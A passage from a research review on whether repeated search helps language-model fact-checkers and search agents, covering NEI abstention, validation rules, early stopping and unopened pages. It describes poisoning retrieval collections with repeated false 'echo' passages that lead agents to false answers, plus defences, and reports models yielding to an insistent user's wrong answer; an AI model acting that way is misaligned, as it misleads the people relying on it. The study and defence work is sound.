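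The researchers checked each claim against two collections. The small collections contained only evidence that annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. Almost any search of a small collection finds the evidence, so most of the errors there must arise after the search.

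They compared five procedures:

- The single pass searches once, using the claim as the query.
- The sufficiency gate asks the model whether the packet is sufficient and, if not, which fact is missing. It can search up to three times.
- The question ledger writes up to three questions before searching, then searches again for any that the packet doesn't answer.
- The dependency controller plans up to four steps and puts each answer into the next query. For the Acme claim, it would have to find Mira's name before asking where Mira was born.
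- The tool agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read, with a limit of six searches.

Qwen3.5 9B ran every procedure and then judged the claim against the packet. Validation rules could change its verdict to NEI.

### When the evidence is easy to find

The table shows accuracy with the small collections.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
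| Single pass | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Sufficiency gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

Repeated search could add almost no evidence here. Of the 228 claims with annotated evidence, the single pass put a complete set in the packet for 226, and the totals for the gate and the ledger were also 226. On 273 of the 293 claims, the gate gave the judge exactly the same input as the single pass did. We can therefore learn little about repeated search from these results, but we can use them to study the errors that remain when the evidence is present.

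The dependency controller did much worse, partly because of how the researchers scored it. It failed to finish properly on 58 of the 293 claims, usually because its plans, answers or quotations broke the strict format required. Each failure counted as an error, even if the judge had returned a verdict. A larger model might follow the format more reliably.

### Abstaining when the evidence is complete

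The single pass returned NEI for 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the packet contained the complete evidence. The judge itself abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the validation rules replaced with NEI.

| Why the final verdict was NEI | Claims |
|---|---|
| The judge would not draw an inference or accept an unusual paraphrase | 7 |
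| The judge did not treat a satirical or fabricated source as a refutation | 4 |
| The judge did not do a calculation or weigh the evidence | 4 |
| A rule about reported statements rejected the verdict | 8 |
| The judge's verdict contradicted its own reasoning | 5 |
| The judge did not mark any single passage as matching its verdict | 3 |
| The judge reported a conflict without marking passages on both sides | 2 |

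The saved records show whether the judge or a rule was responsible. The finer categories for the judge's abstentions are less certain, because Claude proposed them and nobody independently validated them.

Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. One packet described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge declined to rule out that it was a horror film. A film can be both, just as Shakira could hold two citizenships in FEVER's example. Other abstentions were clearly mistakes, as when the judge failed to divide two numbers in the packet to check a percentage.

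The most damaging rule applied to claims containing words such as "said" or "declared", and triggered a second model call to check that the evidence established who had said what and when. But it also applied to a claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, and to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because "states" can be a verb. The rule rejected ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

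Another rule caught real contradictions but could not correct them. One FEVER claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim and rated the passage that way, but then gave the verdict *supported*. The rule changed the verdict to NEI. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the judge's passage ratings would have given the right answer.

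Altogether, the rules replaced 24 verdicts, making ten correct verdicts wrong and five wrong ones correct. On AVeriTeC, they lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The cautious rule tested by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also reduced the performance of all three of their language models. Such rules may still be worthwhile for someone who needs a passage supporting every verdict, but another search will not fix the errors these rules cause.

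### Ten judges with the same evidence

To find out whether other models also abstained too often, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets to ten judges with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each judge's final verdict was NEI for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. Across all ten judges, there were 476 such abstentions. The judges themselves made 391 of them, and the validation rules, which did not yet include the one about reported statements, caused the other 85.

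Larger models did not abstain less. The 9B Qwen model abstained least often, 17 times, while the 27B and 122B Qwen models abstained 37 and 28 times. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims, which suggests those claims or packets were hard for most models. But the researchers did not check whether these packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been correct.

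The effect of the rules also depended on which model was the judge. With the rules, one model gave four more correct verdicts and another gave 15 fewer. A developer who changes the judge therefore needs to test the rules again.

### When the evidence is hard to find

The researchers ran four of the procedures on the full collections. They left out the dependency controller because they reasoned that a larger collection could not fix the controller's formatting failures.

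| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Sufficiency gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

The single pass scored 17 to 29 points lower than it did with the small collections, and no procedure recovered more than a small part of that loss.

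This time, further searches could find missing evidence, because on the two Wikipedia datasets the single pass failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 claims whose evidence was in the collection. Compared with the single pass, the gate delivered complete evidence for one more claim and the ledger for three more. The ledger changed the judge's input on about four claims in five, but across the three datasets it corrected only two more verdicts than it made wrong (18 against 16).

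The tool agent searched the most, but the packets it gave the judge held complete evidence for only 85 Wikipedia claims, compared with 109 for the single pass. Its searches had found complete evidence for 98, so it dropped some of that evidence when selecting passages.

The AVeriTeC result is harder to interpret because the full collections contain web pages instead of annotators' answers. Only 39 of 99 claims had every cited page in their collection. Accuracy also fell for those 39 claims, from 26 correct verdicts to 13, so missing pages don't explain the whole loss.

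The validation rules caused a large part of the remaining error. With the full AVeriTeC collections, they changed 14 correct verdicts to wrong ones and corrected only one. We calculate that the single pass would have scored 49% without the rules, instead of 36%. Turning them off would have raised accuracy more than any of the search procedures did, though some of the extra correct verdicts might not have met the system's standard of evidence.

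### More pages, fewer correct abstentions

The full Wikipedia collection made the judge much worse at recognising insufficient evidence. With the single pass, correct NEI verdicts fell from 24 of 34 to 6 of 34 on FEVER, and from 25 of 31 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. Accuracy on the other Wikipedia claims hardly changed.

The difference seems to be whether the collection contained anything about the claim's subject. The small collections contained nothing about the subjects of 39 of the 65 NEI claims. The other 26 were variants of claims with annotated evidence, so the collections contained related passages.

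| Collection | NEI claims | Correct NEI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Small, nothing on the claim's subject | 39 | 38 (97%) |
| Small, with evidence for a related claim | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| Full Wikipedia | 65 | 14 (22%) |

The judge could easily abstain when the packet was irrelevant, but it often gave a definite verdict when the passages were related to the claim. This happened even in a collection of about 50 passages, so the size of the collection can't be the only cause.

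In the full collection, 48 of the 51 errors on NEI (not enough information) claims were verdicts of *supported* or *refuted*. For each of these verdicts, the judge had marked at least one passage as agreeing, as the rules required, so it must have treated a passage as decisive rather than openly answering without evidence.

Nobody checked whether the packets justified those 48 verdicts. Some might have been right, because FEVER's annotators missed some of the evidence in Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the small collections, which had few related passages, and annotators had already chosen those as evidence for similar claims. The pattern also fits the earlier experiments, in which models declined to answer much more reliably when packets were irrelevant than when they were partial.

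The tool agent gave the correct verdict on more of the claims labelled NEI (not enough information) than the single pass did. It was right on 12 of the 34 NEI claims from FEVER, twice as many as the single pass. In a later test on 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was right on 90 of the 238 NEI claims, compared with 67 for the single pass. Longer searches may have helped it abstain. But in the later test it got 34 fewer of the other claims right, and its packets contained complete evidence less often, so it may have abstained more because it had worse evidence rather than because it judged the evidence better.

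### How firm is the negative result?

The experiment is better at ruling out large gains than small ones. With about 100 claims per dataset, the statistical test could detect a difference only if a procedure corrected at least 8 to 12 more verdicts than it changed from right to wrong. The tool agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +15 points.

Repeating the same procedure also changed the results. When the researchers ran the single pass again on the full collections, its accuracy went from 62.0%, 57.0% and 36.0% to 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%. The judge received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Most of the differences between procedures are no larger than the differences between these two runs.

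Reloading the model between calls may have caused some of the variation, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the model loaded only once. Across the three datasets, the sufficiency gate then corrected seven verdicts and introduced one error, for gains of 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points. The 4.3-point gain, on FEVER 2.0, had an interval of 1.0 to 8.6 points. If the gate had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The ledger corrected 21 verdicts and introduced 19 errors, and the tool agent corrected 34 and introduced 24. The gate is the procedure that most directly checks which fact is missing, so its small gain is worth testing on more claims.

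The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have favoured some procedures over others. On the 714 new claims, which avoid this problem, the tool agent scored 54.2% and the single pass 55.7%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points, so a large gain from this agent on Wikipedia claims is unlikely. But the new test didn't include the gate or any AVeriTeC claims.

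The biggest limitation may be that only one 9B model controlled the searches. The other nine models judged fixed packets and never chose a query. A stronger model might write better queries or keep more of the evidence it finds.

### Does a second search beat the first?

Other researchers have tested stronger models and weaker first searches. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes Papelo, a system that uses GPT-4o and Google. After each search, Papelo prompts GPT-4o either to label the claim true or false or to write one more question.

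On 200 AVeriTeC claims, Papelo's accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 70.5% for a version that wrote all its questions at the start. Papelo's AVeriTeC score, which also requires evidence similar to the annotators', was 49.5%, compared with 34.0% for the other version.

Most of this gain seems to come from the first question rather than the follow-up questions. Papelo used a small trained model to write the first question, while the comparison version used GPT-4o. When GPT-4o also wrote Papelo's first question, accuracy was 72.0%, so the follow-up questions added 1.5 points, or three claims out of 200. The AVeriTeC score was 38.5%, 4.5 points above the comparison version.

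A second search may help more when the first one is weak. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent that could give a verdict or ask for another search. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6%, or six more correct verdicts. On 55 climate claims, it fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, or two fewer.

The first search in that test matched words and returned only three passages, while the second round supplied eight. Part of the gain on AVeriTeC may therefore have come from giving the model more passages. Pavlíček and colleagues' single pass already combined two search methods, reranked the results and supplied up to eight passages, so it left less room for improvement. In the newer test, the model reached 87.3% accuracy on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on the climate claims when given the annotators' evidence, so the second search was still far from finding everything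 the model could use.

That agent was modelled on FIRE (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which was designed mainly to avoid unnecessary searches. The model first judges a claim from memory. If it is confident, it returns *true* or *false*. Otherwise, it writes a search query and tries again with the results. With GPT-4o mini, checking 559 claims cost $0.20 in searches, compared with $2.93 for SAFE, a system that makes a fixed number of searches. Their accuracy was similar.

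Requiring FIRE to search at least twice roughly doubled the search cost and lowered the F1 score for false claims from 0.67 to 0.64 on the dataset the researchers used to choose its settings. The researchers suggest that most claims were easy and that the extra results added noise. But FIRE can answer from memory, so it isn't confined to retrieved evidence.

### Searching compared with not searching

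The largest gains come from studies whose baseline had no search. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, let a model send any number of queries to a separate search system. They tested it on political statements from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, with *true* and *false* as the only possible verdicts. Search raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, from 58.9% to 71.7% for one version of GPT-4.

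Search did not improve the same agent's results on FEVER 2.0. GPT-4 scored 84.7% without search and 84.6% with it, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 71.0%. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned much of Wikipedia in training, while the political claims required news sources. GPT-3.5 also did worse on the political claims when it could search only Wikipedia than when it could search the open web.

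PolitiFact's own articles were the agent's most common source, so it may sometimes have found the site's verdict instead of working one out. When the researchers blocked the site in a version that used the search engine DuckDuckGo, GPT-4's score fell from 70.3% to 66.9%. That was still eight points higher than without search, so finding PolitiFact's verdict explains only part of the gain.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, some with built-in web search, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Each claim had one of six labels, from *true* to *pants on fire*. Web search raised macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The two Gemini models with search did worse than their standard versions and almost never cited a page.

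GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. When the researchers also supplied six summaries of PolitiFact articles, its score rose by another 0.16. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model often only had to recognise the right summary and copy the verdict. The experiment shows that finding an existing fact-check is very useful, but it doesn't show that models can judge incomplete evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may search and judge better.

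### Tests that leave out NEI

The verdicts a system can return also affect whether more searching appears to help. Papelo never returned NEI. When Malon offered GPT-4o all four AVeriTeC labels, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 41.5% because the model chose the rare labels too often. About 85% of the claims were supported or refuted, so removing NEI and conflicting evidence was a sensible way to raise the score, but it also meant that every NEI claim received a wrong verdict.

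Other teams in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition made the same choice. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning system scored 63% overall but only 12% on NEI claims. The average score was 6% on NEI claims, compared with 32% on refuted claims and 36% on supported ones. Three teams, including Papelo's, reported that searching in several rounds helped, but they finished fifth, seventh and sixteenth.

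The rules of the 2025 competition left less time for repeated search. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), systems had to use open models and check each claim in under a minute. Scores on NEI claims remained very low, as described earlier.

Low scores on NEI claims could partly reflect strict scoring, because a system also had to match the annotators' evidence. A human review of the 2024 systems gives a more direct measure. Participants read a sample of 278 packets of evidence that the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When participants judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had returned *refuted* 60.3% of the time, *supported* 11.8% and NEI only 22.1%, so about 72% of the systems' verdicts on these packets were speculative.

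Tests that leave out NEI claims can't detect this problem. FIRE, for example, excluded claims labelled "not supported" from the two datasets that had them. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, the single pass returned 101 correct verdicts on the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, whether it used the small collections or the full one. A test of only those claims would have missed the fall in correct NEI verdicts, from 49 with the small collections to 14 with the full one.

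## Why can further retrieval leave the error in place?

Another search corrects an answer only if the agent looks long enough to find the decisive passage, opens the page that contains it, and changes its answer after reading it. Suppose an agent has wrongly returned *supported* for the Acme claim, and one page in the collection places Alder in Belgium. The error can survive in four ways:

- The agent stops searching before it finds the page.
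- The agent keeps searching without getting anywhere and never settles on an answer.
- The page appears in a list of results, but the agent doesn't open it.
- The agent reads the page and still returns *supported*.

### Stopping too early

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which labels each step of a search as well as the final answer. Experts labelled 190 attempts to answer questions, and GPT-4.1 mini then labelled 28,493. A search result counted as good evidence if it was clear and contained enough information for the query.

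Shao and colleagues found that four agents trained by reinforcement learning gave a final answer without ever retrieving good evidence in 35.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5 7B. In an appendix, they report that the trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of attempts, but they don't explain why this figure is so much higher than 35.3%. The lower figure is better supported because it has an explicit definition and separate results for each agent.

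The 35.3% figure may still understate how often agents answered from partial evidence, because the labelling prompt compared each result with the query that produced it, not with the original question. An agent that searched for Acme's founder and found Mira's name would be counted as having good evidence, even if it had found nothing about her birthplace.

The trained agents answered correctly 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time with no supporting evidence. When their evidence was poor, agents found better evidence fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question, while repeating the same query helped very little. Shao and colleagues observed these choices but did not assign them, so easier questions could explain part of the difference.

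#### Repeated false claims

A search can also end early because the agent has found an answer that looks settled. For multi-step questions, Yang and colleagues added up to eight "echoes" to the collection, which are passages that state the same false answer in different words. The primary source, which gave the true answer, stayed in the collection.

With eight echoes of the false answer, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the trained agent Search-R1 switched to that answer on 58–66% of the questions they had answered correctly without echoes. Echoes of the true answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question without echoes and about 1.9 with eight, whether the echoes were true or false, apparently because it stopped once a passage stated an answer.

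The next table covers only questions that each agent answered correctly without echoes. The last two columns show how often each agent accepted the false answer when there were eight echoes.

| Agent | Reached the source, one echo | Reached the source, eight echoes | Accepted the false answer after reaching the source | Accepted it without reaching the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
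| Trained with exact-match reward | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty for errors | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

The echoes worked mainly by keeping the primary source out of the packet. Each search returned only three passages, so the echoes could fill the list. Agents that reached the source resisted the false answer much better, though they still accepted it in about a quarter to a third of cases. Eight echoes misled these agents no more often than one did. Some of their advantage may come from easier questions, because Yang and colleagues did not control which searches reached the source.

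A sufficiency check might not help here, because the retrieved evidence can be sufficient and still support a false answer. The check could then also end the search. The agent needs a reason to look for the source behind the claim even when the evidence seems complete.

#### Making the agent search past the echoes

Yang and colleagues tried several repairs on Qwen2.5 7B. In the table, the rate at which the model accepted the false answer covers only questions it got right without echoes, while the last two columns cover all questions.

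| Repair, with eight echoes | Accepted the false answer | Reached the source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| *ECHOSPEC* training | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| *ECHOSPEC* training and TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

TrustRAG groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones. It prevented most of the false answers but rarely led the model to the source, so accuracy stayed low. When Search-R1 was forced to take three turns, it made 3.18 searches on average but still accepted the false answer in 55.5% of cases, compared with 69.1% in the main test. More searches help little if the agent keeps searching for the claim instead of the people and places that lead to the source.

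*ECHOSPEC* training teaches the agent to follow those links. In the first stage, a larger model searches with a hint that names the chain of articles leading to the source. The researchers remove the hint from its successful searches and train the agent to imitate them. In the second stage, the agent practises with the penalised reward described earlier, plus a bonus for what it retrieves. The bonus is 0.3 × (*r* + 0.5*s*), where *r* is 1 if the agent found the primary source and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the share of linking articles it found.

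Suppose a question has two linking articles. Finding one of them earns a bonus of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and finding both plus the source earns 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't encourage guessing.

Most of the benefit came from combining the worked examples with the later practice. With only the examples, the agent accepted the false answer in 47.2% of cases, and with only the practice, in 69.4%. Removing the bonus barely changed the acceptance rate, which was 29.1% without it. The training was less effective when a different model wrote the test echoes. The agent then accepted 38.8% of the false answers, compared with 19.0% when the same model wrote the echoes for both training and testing.

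#### Early stopping outside question answering

Agents that edit software documentation make a similar mistake. In *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), seven agents, including some using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received a code change or a report of a documentation gap and decided whether to update the documentation. An audit of 1,267 edits found that in 33.1% the agent had missed decisive evidence and relied on plausible assumptions instead. In 30.1%, it had edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date. Liu and colleagues did not test a fix, but their results show that early stopping also affects models much newer than those in SeekBench.

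### Continuing to search without progress

Other agents search for too long. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 77–94% of search episodes added no new evidence. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but they stopped gaining evidence at nearly the same point. In 48–64% of the wrong attempts, the agent never retrieved a document containing the answer. Harder questions probably explain part of the extra length, but the agents did little to change their approach when their searches failed.

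Language models might fail to change their approach because they don't recognise that the results are useless, or because they recognise it and carry on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these explanations by controlling when a search tool failed. Each HotpotQA question had ten paragraphs to search, and the agent could take up to eight actions. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question.

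After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. This exchange stayed in the copy, so it couldn't affect the search. The seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one.

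At least one agent often continued without expecting further searches to help. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B gave answering immediately a higher chance of success than continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them.

#### Stopping because of the evidence

An agent may stop because it has seen too many useless results or because it is running out of time. To distinguish these causes, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step:

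Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Suppose an agent has seen four results. It answers 30% of the time if all four were useless and 10% of the time if one of the first three was useful. Δ is the first rate minus the second, here +0.20, which suggests that the run of useless results makes the agent stop. An agent that always answers at the eighth action has a Δ of zero, because the earlier results don't affect when it answers. A negative Δ means the agent is more likely to answer if it has already found something useful.

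Without help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four open-weight models. Several changes to the prompt made agents stop sooner without making them stop for the right reason:

- Permission to answer from memory led Qwen3 8B to answer too early. When the tool failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
- Stating the limit of eight actions made the smaller models answer mostly on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models used about twice as many searches but did no better.
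- Stating a rule to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly, for two of the four open-weight models.
- Showing an agent its own count of useless results did not make it stop on that count.

Turning on a reasoning mode didn't solve the problem either. When the tool never worked, Qwen3 32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on also answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

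#### The enforced rule

The repair that worked consistently was to have the program running the agent end the search. The program counts the results that the agent judges useless and resets the count whenever the agent judges one useful. After five useless results in a row, the program removes the search options, so the agent can only answer.

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six conditions that included a working tool, a permanently failing one, and tools that failed for part of the search. The prompt that stated the limit also allowed answers from memory. The researchers didn't test that prompt on the Claude models.

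| Model | No help | Limit stated | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | Not tested | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | Not tested | 65.3% |

The rule raised success for every model, though the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was measured on only 100 questions and could be due to chance. Stating the search limit did about as well or better for some models. The rule's advantage is that the agent stops based on the results, so it doesn't waste searches when a developer raises the limit.

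Much of the gain may come from making the agent answer before its actions run out. When the researchers replaced the agent's judgements with random ones, keeping the proportion of "useless" judgements the same, success was only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points lower. The rule can also make the agent abandon a tool too soon if the tool recovers late, so the threshold of five would need adjusting for other sources.

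These results measure whether answers are correct, not whether the retrieved evidence supports them, because correct answers from memory also count. When the program forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. If every passage was unrelated, none of those 114 answers rested on the retrieved evidence, and a system confined to that evidence should have abstained or returned "not enough information" (NEI).

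The same problem affects the larger gains on fact-checking. The rule raised success on FEVER by 12.9 to 20.1 points, but a random guess in that test was right half the time. A developer who needs grounded answers could keep the stopping rule and have the model abstain where it is now forced to answer, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that version.

An agent can also switch to another source. The researchers gave agents a second search tool that worked and told them to try it when the first was not useful. When the first tool never worked, Llama 3.1 8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the first tool worked. Disabling the failing tool after five useless results made the switch depend on the evidence.

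Most of the retrieval failures in these tests were easy to recognise because the returned paragraphs were unrelated to the question. Agents without the rule also tended to keep searching when the researchers used on-topic paragraphs with all the supporting facts removed. Agents recognised 76–97% of these paragraphs as useless, but after five such judgements, those without the rule stopped searching and answered on only 5–21% of questions.

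### Searching for the wrong facts

An agent can make a reasonable number of searches and still use them on the wrong facts. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two such errors, over-search, which is retrieving a fact that the model can already recall correctly, and under-search, which is relying on memory when the model needs to retrieve.

Over-search was measured as the share of an agent's own search queries that it could answer correctly without searching. This was 20.2% for R1-Searcher and 27.7% for Search-R1. Under-search was measured as the share of steps without a search that contained errors, which was 63% for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1.

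Over-search is not necessarily a mistake when a system is allowed to use only retrieved evidence. An agent that remembers that Alder is in France still has to retrieve a passage that supports this. Under-search is the more serious problem for such a system, although the error rates probably overstate it, because faulty reasoning can also cause errors in steps without a search.

Wu and colleagues tested a fix that changes the training reward, so that an agent earns a point only if its answer is right and every token in its search queries has a probability above a threshold of 40%. Compared with further training on the ordinary reward, this lowered the under-search rate of a 3B model from 42.0% to 34.7%, but lowered over-search only from 21.1% to 19.9%. Average accuracy on seven datasets rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

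This reward encourages agents to write queries confidently, but it doesn't measure whether the retrieved facts are the ones needed to answer the question. MERA and *ECHOSPEC* address that more directly with rewards for finding missing evidence.

### Finding a page without reading it

A search usually returns a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, and the agent decides which pages to open. A page can therefore appear in the results without its decisive passage being added to the evidence packet.

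In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none, and replied that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over that March.

The researchers used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so a model that relied on memory would usually give the old answer. With its own web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of attempts. In a second test, the researchers gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten results for each fact. The share of attempts in which the model opened no page then ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3 8B.

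Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it. The difference was much larger for questions about athletes' clubs, where the open-weight models gave an outdated answer 20.2% of the time from snippets alone and 2.1% of the time after opening and citing a page. The snippets for those questions included the current club 72% of the time and the former club 70% of the time, so they often included both.

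Models that open pages may also be more careful in other ways, so these comparisons don't show how much reading the pages helps. The researchers therefore tested this directly on 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. In one version, the model had to find the right Wikipedia page in the results, and in the other, the prompt already included the page.

| Model | Accepted the old club, page in the results | Accepted the old club, page in the prompt |
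|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. Supplying the page almost eliminated the error for Gemma and gpt-oss but only halved Qwen's errors, so Qwen sometimes failed to use a page it had been given.

#### More results or the right passage

On the harder questions in BrowseComp-Plus, Pagadala and colleagues found the same gap between retrieving a page and using it. They tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, each with up to 20 rounds of searching and opening pages. The conversation included a wrong answer the model had given earlier.

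In one experiment on 100 questions, raising the number of results per search from five to 20 increased recall of documents containing the answer by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +6.0). The agents opened pages containing the answer no more often than before.

In a smaller experiment with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, the researchers intervened later in the search. They either put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results or put the decisive passage directly into the model's context. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

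| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Page placed first, compared with an ordinary search | +22.0 | +10.0 |
| Decisive passage in context, compared with an ordinary search | +57.1 | +26.0 |
| Decisive passage in context, compared with a neutral passage | +51.0 | +22.4 |

Even when the page was placed first, the agent still had to choose to open it. Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in 36–40% of attempts and Nemotron in 38–46%, depending on whether the conversation included the earlier wrong answer. The 10-point gain for Nemotron could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −4.1 to +25.0 points.

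Supplying the passage helped much more, and the comparison with neutral text shows that an arbitrary extra passage would not have helped as much. But this improvement is an upper limit on what a practical repair could achieve, because the researchers had already selected the decisive text. A real system could automatically open the top pages and extract passages, but it might choose the wrong ones.

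#### Having the evidence and never answering

Nemotron gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts, even though the decisive passage was in its context from the start. In those 19, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned nothing when the program prompted it for a final answer.

Nemotron did much worse with a search tool than without one. It answered correctly in 21 of 52 attempts when it had the passage and the tool, but in 93 of 104 attempts when it had the same passages and could not search. Some other settings also differed. The scoring program rejected a few answers because of their formatting, but accepting them raised the first total only to 25, so formatting doesn't explain most of the gap.

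The comparison suggests that a simple repair for this failure would be to remove the search tool once the packet is sufficient and ask for an answer. Pagadala and colleagues did not test that switch within a single search, and it would need a detector that can recognise a sufficient packet. A rule that counts useless results would address the failure less directly, because the agent already had what it needed.

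### Reading the evidence without revising

Finally, a model can read the decisive passage and keep its earlier answer. Pagadala and colleagues tested this without a search tool by giving each model passages that included the answer, either alone or after the model's own earlier wrong answer. The passages and their order were the same in both cases, so any consistent difference must come from the earlier answer.

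The table shows how two of the suggestions described earlier, the model's confident reply and the insistent user, changed accuracy. Changes are in percentage points, relative to a conversation with no suggested answer.

| Model | Earlier confident reply | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% with no suggestion to about 57% after the confident reply. It went back to its wrong answer on 82 of the 383 questions that it could answer correctly from the passages alone. When a user insisted, gpt-oss abstained more often than it accepted the wrong answer. Both responses lose a correct answer, but abstaining is less harmful for someone who needs to avoid speculative verdicts.

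The size of the effect clearly depends on the model, and probably also on the form of the evidence. In Bronder's experiment, Qwen3 32B always followed the contrary evidence, which was a one-letter code. In Pagadala and colleagues' test, the answer was somewhere in up to 3,000 words from several documents, so a model could more easily overlook or misread it.

#### When the old answer remains the stronger one

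Walters and colleagues examined how old and new answers compete inside three models. They gave each model a list of facts that named an athlete's former club, with or without a Wikipedia page that named the current one. They then estimated how strongly each layer favoured each club by converting the model's internal state into scores for possible next words.

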